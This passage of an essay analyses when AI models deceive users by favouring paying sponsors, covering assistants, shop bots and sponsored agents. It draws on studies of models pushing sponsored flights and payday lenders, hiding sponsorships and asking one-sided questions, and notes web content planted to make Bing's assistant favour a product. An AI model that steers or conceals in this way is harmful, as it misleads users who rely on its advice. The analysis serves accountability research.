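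The objection doesn't apply to the study services and payday lenders, where the model should be held to the standard of an assistant. The instructions in those cases began "You are an AI assistant", mentioned no shop, and told the model to promote the sponsors only when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. A person who can't pay the rent and reads a recommendation for a payday lender has good reason to take it as advice.

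### Five ways to favour a sponsor

The next table gives verdicts on five kinds of favouritism. Each verdict applies when the company knows about the payment, the user relies on the recommendation, and the user gets no notice beyond what is normal for the role, such as the shop's name on a shopping bot or the label on a sponsored agent.

| What payment does | General-purpose assistant | Branded shopping bot | Sponsored agent |
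|---|---|---|---|
| Decides which product it recommends | Deceives | Deceives if the shop has a better fit | Doesn't deceive if the product suits the user |
| Makes the description warmer | Usually deceives | Rarely deceives | Doesn't deceive |
| Leads it to omit a flaw that matters to this user | Deceives | Deceives | Deceives |
| Goes unmentioned | Deceives if users would expect to be told | Deceives only about payments customers wouldn't expect | Deceives if the label is missing |
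| Makes it bring up a product the user didn't ask about | Deceives if the product has no label | Doesn't usually deceive | Doesn't deceive |

The simplest case is an assistant whose company was paid for the recommendation. The commuter takes "I'd get the X" to mean that the assistant considered only their interests. The company knows this is false because it took the money, and the commuter bought the X because they believed it. For a shop's bot, it matters who paid. Customers expect a shop to steer them toward its own brand, so doing this doesn't deceive them as long as the product is a good fit. A sponsored agent for the X's maker can recommend the X without deceiving anyone about its loyalty. But if the commuter has said they can't spend more than $100 and the agent says its $300 pair is right for them, it has implied something false, and labeling the agent as sponsored doesn't correct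 that.

Warmer wording is harder to judge. Suppose an assistant gives the same facts about both pairs but calls the X "superb on a train" and the Y "fine". Nobody can prove that the X isn't superb. But the user will take the enthusiasm as the assistant's opinion, so if the company added it because of a payment, the assistant has misrepresented the basis of that opinion. The same words from a shop's bot rarely leave shoppers with a false belief, because they already discount a seller's enthusiasm.

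It takes many replies to show that payment changed the tone. Because Wu and colleagues assigned sponsors at random, an unbiased model would have described the sponsored flight more favourably in at most half of the replies, and probably in far fewer, since it cost twice as much. Grok 4.1 Fast did so at least 93% of the time. A company or a regulator can run such a test, but a traveller reading one conversation can't. Sometimes there is also no product to label. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* gives the example of an answer about retirement planning that subtly favours active fund management over index funds. Such an answer could benefit the fund industry without naming a company.

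Leaving out a flaw can deceive the user, whoever is making the recommendation. If the commuter says their journey takes two hours and the bot knows the X starts to pinch after one, "I'd get the X" falsely implies that the X suits them. Even a speaker who is openly selling implies that the product suits the buyer. No speaker implies that they have listed every fault, so an omission deceives only if it concerns something the user needs. Leaving out the price can deceive in this way, but the checkout page will usually show it before the user pays. The traveller who discovers there that the flight costs $1,400 has lost some time but hasn't bought it under a false belief.

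Leaving out the sponsorship can be deceptive even when everything else is fair. When Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the sponsored flight, it always gave the price and almost never made the flight sound better than the one the traveller wanted, but it left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time. A traveller would have had an accurate comparison with no explanation of why the more expensive flight was in it. They would probably have turned that flight down because of its price, in which case not knowing about the payment didn't affect their choice, though it might have if the two flights had cost the same.

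Failing to label a sponsored agent is more serious than failing to disclose payment in a shop's bot, because without the label the user would mistake a seller's words for the assistant's.

An unrequested alternative does the least harm of the five. Wu and colleagues count it as a breach of Grice's maxim of quantity, because the traveller had asked to book a particular flight and now has to read about another. This is a nuisance, but breaching a maxim isn't always deceptive. A friend who hears that someone is about to buy the Y and asks "Have you seen the X?" implies only that the X may be worth a look. An assistant that asks this implies the same, and misleads if it mentioned the X only because of a payment. A clear label corrects the false impression. Customers expect a shop's bot to suggest something else before the checkout.

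Some labelled ads come close to deceiving users. Microsoft's assistant Copilot shows ads below its answers and introduces them with what the company calls an "ad voice", which explains how the ad relates to the conversation. If the explanation sounds too much like the answer above it, the user may take it for advice and treat the label as a formality.

### When the bias is in the questions

An assistant can also favour a sponsor through the questions it asks before recommending anything. Martino Banchio, an economist writing for Bocconi University, describes asking an assistant for a restaurant and being asked about meat or fish, style and budget. He suggests that by the end, the user may feel that the assistant made the choice. Such questions help when the assistant serves the user's interests, but if a restaurant has paid, they can steer the user towards it.

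Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this with simulated shoppers who had fixed private preferences and were choosing between two products, each scored on three features. One model asked the shopper which of two features mattered more, and the shopper answered honestly. A separate model then recommended a product based on the conversation, the features and the prices. That model wasn't told which product was sponsored, so any bias had to come from the question.

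| What the questioning model was told | Sponsored product chosen in 40 cases |
|---|---|
| Ask about a useful trade-off | 40% |
| The platform benefits from one product, but stay helpful | 40% |
| Ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's | 70% |

The one-sided question left 12 shoppers with a worse product and none with a better one. Li's headphone example shows how. Pair A costs $103 and pair B costs $114. They have the same battery score, but B is much more comfortable and A is much better on a feature Li doesn't name, say noise-blocking. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?"

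- One shopper cares mostly about noise-blocking, a little about comfort and hardly at all about battery life.
- Another cares mostly about comfort, a little about noise-blocking and hardly at all about battery life.

Both shoppers truthfully answer "comfort", and the recommending model picks B for both. On Li's scale, B is worth 0.80 to the shopper who wants comfort, and A is worth 0.53. For the shopper who wants quiet, A is worth 0.76 and B is worth 0.53. The two conversations are identical, so nobody could tell from reading them which shopper got the wrong pair.

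The assistant's question implied something false, even though the shopper answered truthfully and the recommendation followed from the answer. An adviser who asks about comfort and battery life before recommending headphones implies that the answer will help settle which pair is best. But the two pairs had equal batteries, so the answer couldn't settle it, and the assistant avoided asking about the feature that could. When a company designs a general-purpose assistant to do this for a sponsor, the recommendation deceives the shopper. The same questions from a shop's bot are like a paid choice, because the shop sells both pairs and the questions hide the better fit. Leading questions from a sponsored agent are much less likely to deceive, because the user knows the agent is there to sell the advertiser's products and can go back to the assistant to compare.

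Reviewers may also miss this kind of bias. Li had another model review 20 of the conversations with one-sided questions. The model judged the final recommendation consistent with the conversation in all 20, including five in which the shopper had ended up with a clearly worse product. When it assessed whether the question had covered the real trade-off, it flagged all 20. A regulator would therefore have to examine an assistant's questions as well as whether its recommendation follows from the conversation. This could take many conversations, because a biased assistant might not repeat the same leading question. Banchio found that an assistant that doesn't know a user's preferences steers more effectively if it varies its questions and suggestions.

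Li's study offers no evidence that companies do this. The harmful instruction explicitly told the model to leave out the rival's strength, while merely mentioning that the platform would benefit changed no choices. The shoppers were simulated, and all the product categories followed the same simple pattern. The closest commercial example is probably Perplexity's "Sponsored Follow-Up Questions", which the company has reportedly phased out. These suggested what the user might ask next, and the word "Sponsored" showed that someone had paid for them.

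### When the sponsored product really is best

In 16 of Li's 40 cases, the sponsored product was the best one for the shopper, and the one-sided question led to it every time. A company might argue that it can't have deceived these shoppers, because they got what an honest adviser would have recommended.

The sceptic would accept this defence for the recommendation itself. On the role view, the defence also works for a shop's bot and a sponsored agent, but it fails for a general-purpose assistant if the payment influenced the choice at all, because the recommendation then implied something false about how the assistant chose.

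Whether the falsehood mattered depends on what the buyer would have done without it. The payment didn't change which product the assistant recommended, but the buyer's belief that nobody had influenced the recommendation might have led them to buy at once instead of spending an evening reading reviews. In that case the assistant deceived them without making them worse off, and they have much less to complain about than someone who got the wrong pair. If they would have bought the X straight away anyway, the false belief didn't affect their decision.

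Buyers can't tell which of these groups they are in. After the one-sided question, the recommending model picked the sponsored product 28 times, and that product was the best one in 16 of those cases (57%). Li also calculated whether each recommended product would be close to the best for anyone who had given the same answer. This was true of 34 of the 40 recommendations after a neutral question, but only 16 after a one-sided question. Those 16 included just four of the cases where the model picked the sponsored product and it was best. In the other 12 such cases, shoppers got the right product but had no good reason from the conversation to think so.

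To show that it would have recommended the X anyway, a company would have to compare its assistant's behaviour with and without the payment. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* defines commercial influence as this difference:

influence = P(recommends X, given the payment) − P(recommends X, without it)

Both probabilities are for the same user and the same conversation. Since assistants often name different products when someone repeats a question, the company would need to run the conversation many times with the payment and many times without it. If the X comes up in 60% of runs without the payment and 75% with it, the payment's influence is 15 percentage points. The company can then say only that the assistant would probably have recommended the X to a particular user without the payment.

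A company could avoid the problem by letting the assistant choose a product first and charging its maker only afterward. If the charge doesn't affect future choices either, the recommendation is impartial. Users who took the company's silence to mean that no money changed hands would still be mistaken, although they would be right about how the assistant chose. The company could prevent that mistake by disclosing the charge.

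### Who does the deceiving

A false message can involve several parties. The *operator* is the company that offers the chatbot to users and writes its instructions. It may have developed the model itself, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT, or licensed it, as a booking site might. The advertiser pays the operator, and the model generates the message.

In the flight tests, Wu and colleagues' instructions asked models to favour certain airlines but never asked them to hide the sponsorship, and most of the models still didn't mention it. A human clerk who did this would be responsible for it. It is less clear that the models are to blame, because they weren't acting much like a clerk looking after the firm's profits. When Maier and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed how often it recommended the sponsored flight by at most 7 percentage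 points. Raising the traveller's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. The model seems to have followed the hint about sponsors whenever the traveller could afford the flight, largely regardless of what the site would earn.

For some purposes, the model's intentions don't matter. Zhang and colleagues label an agent's report deceptive if it materially misleads the user, whatever the agent intended. They distinguish three forms:

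- *Falsification* is an explicit claim that the record of the agent's actions contradicts.
- *Concealment* is leaving out a material fact the agent knew, in a report that implies completeness or should have included it.
- *Equivocation* is evasive wording about a problem the agent had already seen.

By these definitions, a booking bot that has information about a sponsorship but doesn't mention it may be concealing the sponsorship if it should have done so, which again depends on the bot's role. The labels are useful for choosing between models, but users also need to know which people are responsible, because a model can't pay a refund or redesign a product.

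The operator should usually bear that responsibility, because it accepts the money, decides the role, and can read and influence the conversations. Most of the models in the flight tests favoured sponsors less when told to act only in the customer's interests, and Wu and colleagues argue on this basis that websites should answer for their chatbots. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even with that instruction, so an operator that relies on it has to check whether it works.

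Developers share the responsibility when a model's training makes the problem better or worse. Nearly every model promoted payday lenders to people in financial trouble, but Claude Opus 4.5 did so in no more than 1% of replies to the same instructions, so other developers can't claim that any model would have to comply. Training can also produce partiality with no sponsor involved. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University gave 13 models fictional user profiles. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights that cost $198 more on average to wealthy profiles than to low-income ones. A wealthy user who asked for the cheapest flight and got a more expensive one would have been misled, though perhaps nobody planned it.

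Ads can have a similar effect even when the model isn't told to favour anyone. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Adding a drug ad raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%, even though the ad was clearly labelled. An operator that shows its model ads therefore can't assume that the answers will stay independent. OpenAI avoids this problem by not showing ads to ChatGPT by default. But a user can still share an ad and ask about the product, and Shryock's figures suggest that OpenAI can't rely on its promise of independence in that case without testing it.

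The advertiser's responsibility depends on what it bought. A headphone maker that pays only for a labelled ad isn't deceiving anyone, even if the operator secretly lets the payment affect the assistant's answers. If the maker pays for a hidden preference, it and the operator are both deceiving users. Sellers can also act alone. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* cites an experiment in which manipulated web content made Bing's assistant 2.5 times as likely to recommend a target product when people asked about cameras. A seller that does this deceives the operator as well as users, but the operator stops being a victim if it learns of the manipulation and does nothing. The paper suggests disclosure for paid advertising, competition law for companies that favour their own products, and better security against outsiders.

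Sometimes customers are misled about a sponsorship even though nobody decided to hide it. Suppose an airline buys "priority placement" on a booking site and assumes that the site will tell customers. The site adds the airline to its bot's instructions and assumes that the bot will mention the sponsorship if it matters. The developer trained the model to follow an operator's instructions, and nobody instructed the model to disclose anything. The first customers are misled because they take a paid recommendation for an impartial one, and the site owes them a correction. If somebody at the site then reads the conversations, notices that the bot isn't disclosing the sponsorship and leaves the instructions as they are, the site is deceiving later customers.
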